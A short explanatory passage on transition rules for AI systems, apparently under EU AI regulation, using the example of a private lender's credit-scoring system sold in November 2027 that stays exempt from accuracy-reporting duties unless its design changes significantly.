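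Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So a private lender could keep using a credit-scoring system first sold in November 2027, and the provider would not have to report the system's accuracy for any person or group under these rules unless its design changed significantly.
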